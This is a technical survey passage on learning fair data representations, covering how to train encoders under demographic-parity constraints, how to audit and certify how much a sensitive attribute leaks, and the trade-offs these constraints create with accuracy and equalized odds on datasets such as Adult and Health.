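They suggest a way to estimate the smallest feasible value of each cap. For ε₁, the estimate is the KL term of an ordinary variational autoencoder of the same size whose decoder receives S. For ε₂, it is the entropy of S. But the entropy of S is the largest value that I(Z; S) can take, so a cap above it, which is 0.64 nats in Adult, has no effect. In principle, neither cap has a positive minimum, because a code of pure noise satisfies every cap, a fact that their own proof of strong duality uses.

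Song and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- German has 1,000 credit applicants, and S is whether a person's age exceeds a cut-off.
- Adult has more than 40,000 people, and S is sex.
- Health has more than 60,000 patients. S combines nine age bands with two sexes, which makes 18 groups.

The encoder, decoder and adversary each had one hidden layer of 50 units, and Z had 30 dimensions for Health and 10 for the other datasets. The constrained quantities stayed below their caps across a range of settings. On Adult, the parity gap of a later classifier rose as the caps loosened. This trend was less clear on German because the gap was already very low.

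They then compared one run with learned multipliers against a grid of 25 runs with fixed ones, combining five values of λ₁ with five of λ₂. For four values of ε₂, the single run gave representations with more information about X given S than the grid did, with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. The learned multipliers did better partly because the grid was coarse: λ₂ took only the values 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2 and 5. But a user without prior knowledge would probably start with a similar grid.

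How closely a run approaches its cap also depends on the adversary. Song and colleagues varied the number of adversary updates per round and estimated both kinds of information on test data:

| Adversary updates per round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: information about S (cap 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Adult: information about X given S | 10.46 | 10.94 | 9.75 | 9.54 |
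| Health: information about S (cap 0.30) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Health: information about X given S | 16.60 | 16.47 | 16.65 | 16.75 |

They conclude that more updates bring the result closer to the cap. This is true of Health but not of Adult, where the result with ten updates was furthest below the cap. All eight values are at or below the cap, though a run at exactly 0.10 has no margin for error in the estimate.

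Simpler forms of the method are still in use. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, adjust λ once per pass through the data when training a classifier for college admissions. The user sets a target for the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. If the ratio is 0.60 and the target is 0.80, λ rises by 0.25 times the step size, where 0.25 is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80. For stability, they keep λ between 0.1 and 1.0, a much narrower range than Song and colleagues allow. This upper limit would have stopped the left half of the earlier example at a gap of 0.506. Their system has no decoder, and its adversary receives only the classifier's output, so it limits that classifier's gap but not Δ*.

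### How training fails

A weak adversary is the most dangerous failure because all the training metrics look good while Z still leaks S. The adversary predicts S poorly, so the multiplier falls and the reconstruction loss improves. Knobbout suggests training against a series of adversaries of increasing strength. The problem can be detected by freezing the encoder, rescaling Z and training new, larger auditors from scratch. If they score clearly higher than the training adversary did, the encoder has adapted to that adversary's weaknesses. The remedies are more adversary updates per round and a larger adversary network. Knobbout also dampens the interaction between the two networks to keep training stable, and builds up the encoder in stages, which makes the model grow during training.

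Multipliers usually oscillate because the encoder takes time to respond. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the constraint is violated, so it is too high by the time the constraint holds, and the reconstruction loss then worsens until λ comes back down. A smaller step size for the multipliers generally fixes this. If the gap instead jumps between two distant values, as in the right half of the earlier table, the frontier is probably concave and a smaller step will not help. The data holder can then mix the two encoders at random, as in the two-feature example.

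If the networks cannot meet ε, the multiplier climbs to its upper limit while the constraint still fails. Poor training, such as a learning rate that is too low, can produce the same symptom. It is the more likely cause when the encoder outputs a normal distribution, because such an encoder can always meet ε by ignoring its input. Restricted encoders, such as networks made of one-to-one layers, may be unable to meet ε however well they are trained.

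The last failure is a collapsed Z, in which the encoder gives nearly everyone the same distribution of codes. All the constraints hold, so the parity figures look perfect. The signs are a KL term close to 0 and a reconstruction loss no better than a decoder would get without the code. The usual causes are a tight cap on C₁ or a large λ₁, which is why Song and colleagues chose smaller values for λ₁ than for λ₂ in their grid. If loosening the cap on C₁ doesn't lower the reconstruction loss, ε may be too strict for the data.

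### Editing an existing encoder's embeddings

Many data holders now start from a large pretrained encoder and don't want to train another. They can instead edit its output, the embedding, and release the edited version. Because the edited embedding is a function of the original, its Δ* cannot be higher than the original's, and its reconstruction loss with the best decoder cannot be lower. Editing therefore cannot recover information that the first encoder discarded.

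The older editing methods are linear, so they are weak against nonlinear rules. One of them, which Kleindessner and colleagues include in their comparison, trains a linear classifier to predict S, projects the embeddings so that this classifier no longer works, and repeats. Fair PCA also works on embeddings and has the same weakness.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, sort the coordinates of the embedding into a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which it doesn't. For each coordinate they compute two variances: V_y, within the classes of the task label, and V_s, within the sensitive groups. The coordinate goes to the Fair Space if

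V_s / (V_y + V_s)

is above one half, meaning that its values cluster more tightly by class than by group. During training, a penalty reduces the dependence between the Fair Space and S, and a second term with the opposite sign increases it in the Sensitive Space. Both use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure that, like MMD, can detect nonlinear dependence.

The separate space appears to help. When the task was to predict whether people had labelled a photographed face attractive, an ordinary classifier had a parity gap between the sexes of 0.53. Penalising dependence in the whole embedding lowered the gap to 0.27, and the full method lowered it to 0.18, with similar accuracy in both cases. The method worked better with missing values of S than with wrong ones. The gap was 0.28 when 30 per cent of the values were missing, but the improvement disappeared when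 30 per cent were wrong.

In those experiments FairSplit trained the encoder together with the classifier. It edits existing embeddings only in a further test, with three frozen image encoders: two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small projection to 256 coordinates and chose the Fair Space using one label, high cheekbones. They then trained a new linear classifier on it to predict a different label, age, without using S:

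| Frozen encoder | Gap without FairSplit | Gap with FairSplit | Coordinates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 174 of 256 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.234 | 0.122 | 168 of 256 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.235 | 0.091 | 166 of 256 |

The new classifiers kept at least 95 per cent of the original average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks people. So the edit carried over to a second task. However, the two labels are related, and the result could be different for a less similar task.

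FairSplit needs a task label, has no reconstruction loss, and uses fixed weights set by the user in place of ε, so it solves a different problem from the constrained one. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound on the gap, but it covers only linear classifiers and concerns their average scores, not their yes/no decisions. The bound also grows with the size of the classifier's weights, which the data holder doesn't control. In their tests, a nonlinear model could still recover S from the Fair Space. A data holder with a parity threshold would therefore have to train a decoder on the Fair Space to find out how much of X it retains, and a nonlinear auditor to estimate Δ*.

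## Testing whether the encoder keeps to the threshold on new data

The adversary used to train an encoder can badly underestimate how much the encoder leaks. Gitiaux and Rangwala demonstrated this on two artificial datasets. Swiss Roll contains points on two rolled-up sheets in three dimensions, one sheet for each group. DSprites contains small images of hearts, squares and ellipses, with the shape as the sensitive attribute. They trained each encoder with an auditor that estimated the parity gap, froze the encoder, and then trained a new network to predict S from fresh samples of Z. The table gives medians of 100 runs:

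| Dataset | Training method | Reconstruction loss | Gap, training auditor | Gap, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll | Adversary, cross-entropy | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss Roll | Adversary, balanced score | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Swiss Roll | Noise added to Z | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| DSprites | Adversary, cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | Adversary, balanced score | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
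| DSprites | Noise added to Z | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With ε = 0.10, a data holder who trusted the training adversary would release all four adversarially trained encoders, and a later user could reach a gap four to eight times the threshold. Each training adversary had seven hidden layers, but the new network had two advantages. The encoder stayed fixed while the new network trained, and the new network started from the frozen layers of the decoder, which had already learned to unfold Z. The decoder did not receive S, so anything computed from its layers is a function of Z and counts towards Δ*. Even the new network's gap is only a lower bound on Δ*.

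### How much a sample can reveal

An auditor can go wrong in two ways. It may measure the gap of a given rule imprecisely, an error that shrinks as the test set grows. Or it may never find the rule with the largest gap. Gitiaux and Rangwala study the second error. Their main tool is the chi-squared mutual information between X and Z,

I_χ²(X; Z) = average over x of ∫ (p(z | x) − p(z))² / p(z) dz,

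which is large when each person's codes are rare in the population as a whole. For a deterministic encoder that uses K different codes, it is always K − 1. Many codes make an auditor's work harder, as their proof shows:

1. Let all K codes be equally common, and flip a coin for each code to decide which group everyone with that code belongs to. The code then determines S, so Δ* is 1.
2. An auditor learns from n records. A new person has a code that does not occur in those records with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, and the auditor can then only guess.
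3. On average, the gap that the auditor reaches is therefore at least (1 − 1/K)ⁿ below Δ*.

With 10,000 records, this shortfall is negligible for 1,000 codes, 0.37 for 10,000 codes and 0.90 for 100,000. A one-to-one encoder of continuous data can produce unlimited codes, so for any sample size there is some population in which Δ* is 1 and no auditor detects more than a tiny part of it.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but a particular audit may still succeed. In most real data, people with similar codes tend to belong to the same group, so an auditor can generalise from the codes it has seen.

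An auditor fails completely only if the population is spread over far more codes than the sample has records. Gitiaux and Rangwala overstate how hard gaps are to detect in one example, where they conclude that no auditor would find any gap. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into infinitely many cells of shrinking width, use the cell number as Z, and assign each cell to a group by coin flip. The ordinary mutual information between X and Z is about 2.05 nats, while the chi-squared version is infinite. But half of all people are in the first cell and a sixth are in the second, so an auditor with 1,000 records has seen the cells of about 97 per cent of people and can find a gap of roughly 0.97.

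The second theorem covers the opposite case. If the chi-squared information within each group s is finite, some auditor comes within

2 × Σₛ √( I_χ²(X; Z | S = s) / nₛ )

of Δ* on average, where nₛ is the number of people from that group in the sample.

### Adding noise to the representation

Gitiaux and Rangwala make the chi-squared information finite by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the encoder's output t(x). They don't need an adversary network, because the noise gives each person's code a known distribution. Training works as follows:

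1. Split each batch in half. From the first half, estimate each group's density as the average of normal curves centred on its members' outputs t(x).
2. On the second half, estimate the gap. With equal groups, Δ* is the average of |P(S = 1 | Z) − P(S = 0 | Z)| over all people, and the estimated densities give these probabilities.
3. Lower reconstruction loss + λ × estimated gap by gradient descent.
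4. After training, assign each person to the group with the higher estimated density, leaving that person's own record out of the estimate. The balanced error rate gives the reported gap, 1 − 2 × BER.

They choose σ so that the reported gap is similar on training and test data.

If no output t(x) has a norm above A, the auditor's average shortfall is at most

2 exp(A² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁).

The proof in their appendix gives a different exponent, but a more direct argument confirms this bound. The shortfall is at most the sum of the two groups' density errors, ∫ |estimated − true| dz. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with a normal density of mean 0 and variance σ² as the weight, the expected error for group s is at most exp(A² / 2σ²) / √nₛ. The bound therefore holds without the factor of 2 in front.

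With A = 1 and 10,000 people in each group, the bound is:

| Noise σ | Bound on the shortfall | Most information Z can hold about X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 2 nats |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 nats |

No gap exceeds 1, so the last bound is useless. The final column follows from a standard result on noisy channels, which limits the information in Z to A² / 2σ². This limit is also the exponent in the bound, so each extra nat that Z could hold multiplies the bound by 2.7. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, a representation of the Adult census data held about 10 nats. A useful guarantee from the theorem would then require trillions of records.

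The case for the method at low noise is therefore empirical. On Swiss Roll, once σ² exceeded 0.1, the reported gap was at least as large as the gap of every ordinary test network of any size that Gitiaux and Rangwala trained. On Adult and on a set of patient records, the reported gap was too low with little noise and high enough with more. But the gap of the network built on the decoder's layers, which produced the figures in the first table, still exceeded the reported gap by 0.05 on Swiss Roll and 0.06 on DSprites. With ε = 0.10, the Swiss Roll encoder would pass with a reported gap of 0.08, although a user could reach a gap of 0.13.

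The noise also raised the reconstruction loss on Swiss Roll from at most 0.09 to 1.19, but did not measurably raise it on DSprites. On Adult, they predicted income using σ = 0.015. The trade-off between accuracy and parity was worse than with adversarial training at small parity gaps and better at larger ones. Even if no output had a norm above 0.1, the exponent in the bound would be 22, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that encoder.

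### An automated search for S

Cerrato and colleagues studied the problem on a much larger scale. They compared eight methods on six datasets. Tuning and training the encoders took about 225,000 model fits. Each method minimised (1 − γ) × label loss + γ × fairness loss, for eleven values of γ from 0 to 1 and on 15 random splits of the data. They then used an automated machine learning tool, which tries many kinds of model and settings, to predict S from each representation. This took another 110,000 fits.

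The methods fell into two groups:

- **Random or quantised codes.** These were two versions of the variational autoencoder and two networks with binary units. As γ rose, the search did little better than chance.
- **Deterministic continuous codes.** These included an adversarially trained classifier, a network built from invertible layers, and the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. The search stayed well above chance at many or all values of γ.

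One of the two binary networks was deterministic, so randomness is not essential. This pattern fits the chi-squared theorems, because either noise or a limited number of codes is enough to keep the chi-squared information finite.

On Compas, the adversarially trained classifier made decisions with little disparity, although its representation still contained information about S. Cerrato and colleagues think a weak final classifier can explain this. When S and the label are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label badly also makes similar decisions for the groups, so a small gap in one model's decisions is poor evidence about Δ*.

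The comparison has two limitations. The settings of each method were tuned for label prediction alone, with γ = 0, so some methods might have hidden S better with other settings. The experiments also measured label accuracy, not reconstruction loss, so a low score at high γ could come from a representation that contains almost no information.

They explain the deterministic methods' leaks with their theorem about one-to-one layers, which they describe as an impossibility result for deterministic networks with activations such as tanh. They argue that these activations make the whole layer one-to-one, even when it has fewer outputs than inputs.

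That argument fails because a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix before it applies the activation, and the matrix can discard a direction. In the two-feature example, where only X₁ differs between the groups, the layer tanh(0 × X₁ + 1 × X₂) is deterministic and has a one-to-one activation, yet its output is independent of S, so Δ* is 0. The fair PCA of Kleindessner and colleagues is also deterministic. It removes all dependence on S when the groups are normally distributed with equal covariance, and it can keep all but one of the original dimensions.

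Fair PCA fitted on a finite sample removes a slightly wrong direction. In the two-feature example with 10,000 people per group, the typical error leaves a Δ* of about 0.006, far below any practical threshold.

The theorem applies to most weight matrices when the data contain finitely many distinct records, because a random matrix almost never gives two of them exactly the same code. The experiments therefore show that the usual training methods rarely remove S from continuous deterministic codes, but they do not show that such codes can never be fair.

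### Certificates for every later rule

Failing to recover S proves little, because a stronger method might succeed. Several researchers have therefore looked for a certificate, a provable upper bound on Δ*. According to *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), a practical certificate should hold with high probability for the data holder's actual finite sample, make no assumptions about the data distribution or the later user's model, and be below 1 on real data. Gitiaux and Rangwala's bound fails the first condition because it concerns the average over all possible samples. Methods that rely on a trained adversary fail because nobody can compute how far that adversary is from the best one.

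*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) trains two invertible networks, one for each group, so that the best adversary can be computed. Because the networks are invertible, a change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of Z in each group from the density of X. The best adversary picks the group with the higher density at z, and averaging its guesses over samples gives Δ*.

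They illustrate the advantage with points in a plane. Group 0 forms two clusters, at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). An encoder that flips the sign of both coordinates for group 1 makes the groups identical and keeps the label easy to predict. Over 100 random starts, their method reliably found a truly fair representation, while adversarial training rarely did.

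With these encoders, a decoder that receives S can invert the matching network and rebuild every record exactly, but the encoder needs S for every new person.

The certificate is exact only for the densities the data holder supplies, which in practice are estimates. Suppose both groups are normal with variance 1, and the data holder estimates the mean of group 1 as 1.0 when it is really 0.9. If the encoder subtracts each group's estimated mean, the certificate is 0, but the true gap is 0.04. In general, Δ* is at most the certificate plus the total variation distances between the estimated and true densities of the two groups. Balunović and colleagues found that their certificates bounded the accuracy of real adversaries on several tables. But Jovanović and colleagues point out that bounding the error of a density estimate requires assumptions about how smooth the true density is.

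Their own method, FARE, instead restricts the encoder to a small set of codes. A decision tree divides the feature space into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same code. The data holder counts the members of each group in each cell and puts confidence limits on the group shares. These limits give an upper bound on the balanced accuracy of the best adversary, and the certificate is twice that bound minus 1. The certificate covers every rule that uses the k codes, because such a rule can only choose which codes to approve.

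A simpler certificate along the same lines shows what the number of codes costs. Take a test set with n people from each group that played no part in training. The rule with the largest true gap is some fixed set of codes. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean, that rule's measured gap is less than √(ln(1/δ)/n) below its true gap with probability at least 1 − δ. The largest measured gap over all rules is at least as big. So, with the same probability,

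Δ* ≤ largest measured gap + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

With 10,000 people per group and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 0.015. But the largest measured gap rises with the number of codes, because chance differences between the groups add up. If all codes are equally common and the true gap is 0, typical results are:

| Codes | Certificate | Most information Z can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.3 nats |
| 100 | 0.07 | 4.6 nats |
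| 1,000 | 0.19 | 6.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 9.2 nats |

An encoder with 100 codes can pass at ε = 0.10, but one with 1,000 codes cannot, however fair it is. As with added noise, a data holder who wants a certificate without assumptions must accept a representation that holds little information and therefore has a high reconstruction loss.

Jovanović and colleagues report that FARE's certificates on real tabular data are sometimes lower than the gaps measured with earlier methods. But when Luo and colleagues tried to meet set thresholds with FARE, its certificates were often several times ε, and different settings produced only one to three distinct representations per dataset.

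### A guarantee at a chosen threshold

Luo and colleagues let the user choose both ε and the failure probability δ. Their algorithm, FRG, works as follows:

1. **Split the data.** Put most of the records in a set D_c and the rest in a set D_f. In the experiments, D_f was 10 per cent of the training data.
2. **Train a candidate encoder on D_c.** Minimise the loss of a variational autoencoder subject to an upper confidence bound on the gap staying below ε, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. An adversary takes one to ten training steps after each update of the encoder.
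3. **Train a separate adversary.** Freeze the candidate and use D_c again to train a network that predicts S from Z.
4. **Test on D_f.** Apply the adversary to these unused records and compute a confidence interval for the difference between the rates at which it answers "1" in the two groups.
5. **Accept or refuse.** If both ends of the interval are within ε of 0, return the encoder. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

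The algorithm does not try a second candidate after a refusal. If each of ten unfair encoders had a 10 per cent chance of passing an independent test, at least one would pass 65 per cent of the time. A data holder who wants several attempts can fix the number of attempts in advance and divide δ by it.

Step 2 uses the same data repeatedly, so its confidence bound is too optimistic. Luo and colleagues compensate by widening the interval during training, usually by a factor of 2. However, their 2025 formula multiplies the entire bound on Δ* − ε by this factor. This cannot change the bound's sign, so it has no effect on whether the constraint holds. Implementations should widen the interval itself, as Luo and colleagues did in the 2023 version.

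They compared FRG with six other methods, including FARE and the methods of Madras et al., Song et al. and Gupta et al. The Adult and Health datasets had sex as S, and the Income dataset of 195,000 Californians had five marital statuses as S. They trained each method 20 times on different random samples, with δ = 0.1 and four or five thresholds per dataset.

FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90 per cent of the runs and returned an encoder at least 90 per cent of the time. Most of the other methods exceeded ε more often than FRG did, especially when ε was small and when the later task was to predict S. FARE kept to the thresholds on all three datasets and a variational method did so on Adult and Health, but both tended to predict less accurately than FRG.

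Part of the difference comes from how the settings were chosen. The other methods used the most accurate settings whose gap was within ε on validation data. An encoder that only just meets a threshold on one sample will often exceed it on the next. FRG leaves a margin by design, and a data holder could give other methods a margin too. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a failure rate of 10 per cent or less. A method that never failed in 20 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

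### A worked test

Suppose the separate adversary answers "1" for 53 per cent of group 1 and 47 per cent of group 0 in D_f, a gap of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.10. Luo and colleagues pair each person from one group with a person from the other and average the differences, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. With m pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(2 ln(2/δ) / m).

For 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.077. The alternative is Student's t-test, which uses the observed spread of the differences and assumes that their average is close to normally distributed:

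| Pairs | Method | Margin | Upper limit on the gap | Result at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hoeffding | 0.077 | 0.137 | No Solution Found |
| 1,000 | t-test | 0.037 | 0.097 | passes |
| 10,000 | Hoeffding | 0.024 | 0.084 | passes |
| 10,000 | t-test | 0.012 | 0.072 | passes |

Luo and colleagues found Hoeffding's inequality too conservative for their data and used the t-test instead. The inequality is too conservative partly because it was applied to pairs of people. Applied to individuals rather than to pairs, it gives a margin of 0.055 with 1,000 people per group, but the encoder would still fail the test.

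Pairing also leaves records unused when one group is smaller. On Adult, D_f holds about 2,500 people, of whom about 800 are women, so there are at most 800 separate pairs. If the adversary outputs 1 for half of each group, the t-test margin is 0.041, so no encoder could pass at ε = 0.04. Comparing the two groups' rates using all 2,500 people gives a margin of 0.035.

The margins grow quickly with more than two groups. For the five marital statuses in Income, the method needs 25 confidence intervals, each with a failure probability of δ/25. The two smallest groups each have about 230 people in D_f, so a rate near one half has a margin of about 0.09 in each. This may be why the thresholds for Income start at 0.16 rather than 0.04.

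These margins cover only the sampling error in one adversary's gap. The proof assumes that this adversary is the best possible, and more test data cannot make up for a weak one. On Swiss Roll, the training adversary found a gap of 0.05, while a new network found 0.79. With 10,000 pairs, the upper limit on the training adversary's gap would be 0.074, so the encoder would pass at ε = 0.10. FRG trains a separate adversary on a frozen encoder, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

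An adversary trained for ordinary accuracy can predict the larger group for everyone. Every difference is then 0, the t-test interval has no width, and the encoder passes at any ε, which makes the test meaningless. Giving the two groups equal total weight in the adversary's training avoids this.

Testing several adversaries widens the margin only slightly. A data holder can train ten of them on D_c, with different architectures and with Z rescaled, and take the largest upper limit on D_f. Each interval uses δ/10 to keep the overall failure probability at δ. With 10,000 pairs, this raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.024 to 0.033, so an encoder whose largest measured gap is 0.06 still passes at ε = 0.10.

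The guarantee applies only to people drawn from the same population as the test data. Changes in X or S can invalidate it, but changes in the later task's labels can't, because the test doesn't use them. The earlier encoder, which subtracts group means of −1 and +1 from a normal feature, leaves a gap of 0. If the mean of group 1 later rises to 1.3, the same encoder has a gap of 0.12, which exceeds the threshold. The data holder therefore has to repeat the test on recent records.

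## What the constraint does to later predictions

An encoder can pass every demographic parity test at the threshold ε and still make later predictions much worse. How much worse depends largely on the base rates, which are the shares of each group with a positive outcome on whatever a user wants to predict.

### The base-rate bound

Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates for a later task, such as predicting who has a high income. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when the base rates differ, no rule with a small parity gap can be accurate in both groups. Parikh and colleagues credit the same inequality, for exact parity, to a 2019 paper by McNamara and colleagues. For a rule with approval rates p₀ and p₁ and error rates e₀ and e₁, the proof is short:

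1. In each group, p − b equals the share of people whom the rule wrongly approves minus the share whom it wrongly refuses. The error rate is the sum of these shares, so it is at least |p − b|.
2. The distance from b₀ to b₁ is at most the distance from b₀ to p₀, plus the rule's parity gap |p₁ − p₀|, plus the distance from p₁ to b₁. Hence |b₁ − b₀| ≤ e₀ + gap + e₁.
3. The gap of any rule that uses only Z is at most Δ*, so

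e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − Δ*.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult census data, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.197. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, and Parikh and colleagues get 0.195 and 0.19 from slightly different versions. With a difference of 0.197, a threshold of 0.2 is too loose for the bound to have any effect. At stricter thresholds it gives:

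| ε | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates | Smallest possible error rate in the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.099 |
| 0.04 | 0.157 | 0.079 |
| 0.16 | 0.037 | 0.019 |

The bound applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so all the errors can fall on one group. For example, a rule could use everyone's true income and make mistakes only to equalise the approval rates. If it approves 31.0 per cent of both groups, it makes no mistakes about men and wrongly approves 19.7 per cent of women. Women are a third of the sample, so the overall error is 6.4 per cent. If it approves 11.3 per cent of both groups, it wrongly refuses 19.7 per cent of men, almost two-thirds of the men with high incomes, and the overall error is 13.3 per cent. A user who minimises the overall error will therefore tend to put the mistakes on the smaller group.

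Real classifiers make many mistakes even without a constraint. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income on Adult, with an adversary attached to its last hidden layer:

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Sum of the error rates | Difference between the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
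| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

The unconstrained network's summed error of 0.275 was already above 0.197, so the bound did not force it higher. Cutting the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 added only 0.020 to the summed error, but the last reduction, to 0.028, added 0.065 more. These gaps are for the network's own classifier, and Δ* may be larger.

The bound matters most for outcomes that users could otherwise predict almost perfectly. If the summed error on the original data were 0.02, an encoder that met ε = 0.04 would raise it to at least 0.157 for a task with Adult's base rates. A data holder who doesn't know the later task can still list some plausible ones and compare the groups' base rates for each. The bound doesn't force any error on tasks with equal base rates.

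Zhao and Gordon also derive an upper limit on the difference between the groups' error rates, which they present as a benefit of fair representations. The limit is the sum of the two groups' unavoidable errors, the distance between their distributions, and the disagreement between the best rules for each group. Shrinking the distance cannot make the limit smaller than the difference in base rates, because if the groups look alike in Z but have different outcomes, their best rules must either differ or make errors. On Adult the limit is therefore never below 0.197, whereas the actual difference was 0.115 with no constraint and 0.112 with the strongest adversary.

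### Equalized odds and its conflict with parity

Equalized odds, another definition of group fairness, requires a rule to approve the same share T of the people with a positive outcome in each group, and the same share F of the people with a negative outcome. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, with T = 1 and F = 0, but violates demographic parity whenever the groups' base rates differ.

A rule that satisfies equalized odds approves a share bT + (1 − b)F of a group with base rate b. Its parity gap is therefore

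(T − F) × |b₁ − b₀|.

If a rule satisfies equalized odds, keeping its demographic parity gap within ε limits T − F, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, to at most ε / |b₁ − b₀|, where b₁ and b₀ are the two groups' base rates. On Adult, ε = 0.04 limits T − F to 0.20 and the balanced accuracy of the income prediction to 0.60, while ε = 0.16 limits balanced accuracy to 0.91. At exact parity, T must equal F, so the rule is no better than chance. A more accurate rule on the same representation can exist, but it will not satisfy equalized odds.

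### The 2026 study of invariance

Parikh and colleagues tested how much these conflicts matter in practice, using five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from chest X-rays. The tabular part had 1,800 runs, covering four base-rate settings and three random seeds. For each combination of dataset, setting and seed, they trained 28 encoders, which varied in constraint strength (seven values), network width (two) and feature set (two). They also trained two ordinary classifiers for comparison.

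The encoders were fair normalizing flows, the invertible networks of Balunović and colleagues. They have no decoder or reconstruction loss, so the results concern hidden group information in general rather than the performance lost by using a particular autoencoder. The next table compares an ordinary classifier with one trained on the most strongly constrained encoder. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

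| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch census, high-level occupation | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime, high violent crime | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit, default | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| Compas, reoffending | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
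| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

These figures come from tables for which Parikh and colleagues had removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. In the Adult training data, this cut women's base rate from 0.11 to 0.06 and left men's at 0.31, so the difference rose to 0.25. In the X-rays, they removed half of the women with the disease. On the Dutch data, however, the effect does not depend on the removal. With the original base rates of 0.33 and 0.63, the constrained encoder's AUROC was also 0.71 and its equalized-odds gap was 0.27. The summed error there was 0.70, more than twice the bound of about 0.29.

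Hiding the group reduced the parity gap on all seven tasks, but the equalized-odds gap grew on four and shrank on three. The effect on equalized odds also depends on the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. The figures in the table use the cut-off that maximises T − F on validation data, which was about 0.2 on Adult. At a cut-off of 0.5, hiding the group lowered Adult's equalized-odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the classifier then predicted a high income for very few people. Among the five tabular datasets, only the Dutch data had a larger gap at that cut-off, 0.22 against 0.06.

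Hiding the group also made scores harder to interpret. If men and women have the same distribution of scores but different base rates, the same score must correspond to different chances of a high income for men and women. On Adult, the predicted probabilities averaged 0.12 too high for women and 0.11 too low for men. The ordinary classifier's average for women was off by 0.01.

Parikh and colleagues prefer a class-conditional constraint, which gives Z the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. Any prediction rule that uses only Z then satisfies equalized odds. In their main results for Adult, AUROC was 0.86, the parity gap 0.17 and the equalized-odds gap 0.08. But their appendix lists an equalized-odds gap of 0.41 to 0.48 for the same kind of encoder on each of the three seeds, so the 0.08 figure needs checking. The constraint also requires the label, which a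 data holder does not have when releasing Z for unknown tasks.

### Why parity breaks when base rates shift

The distribution of Z within a group is a mixture of its distributions among people with positive and negative outcomes, weighted by the group's base rate. An encoder can achieve parity by making these mixtures match across groups at the base rates in the training data, but they will no longer match if one group's base rate later changes.

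Suppose an encoder outputs one of two codes, and code A has these frequencies:

| | Base rate | Code A if positive | Code A if negative | Code A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Group 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Δ* is initially 0. If the base rate in group 0 later rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the distribution of features within each outcome class stays the same, then 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.43 of the group will receive code A. Δ* rises to 0.12, even though the encoder has not changed. This increase is the change in the base rate, 0.20, times the difference between the rates at which the two outcome classes receive code A, 0.60.

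More generally, if one group's base rate changes by d in this way, Δ* can rise by at most d. A data holder who expects the base rate of a known outcome to move by up to 0.03 can therefore train with a threshold of ε − 0.03. Luo and colleagues point out that changes in later labels leave their guarantee intact, which is true when the features stay the same, because Z then doesn't change either. The guarantee fails here because the group's mix of features changes along with the outcome.

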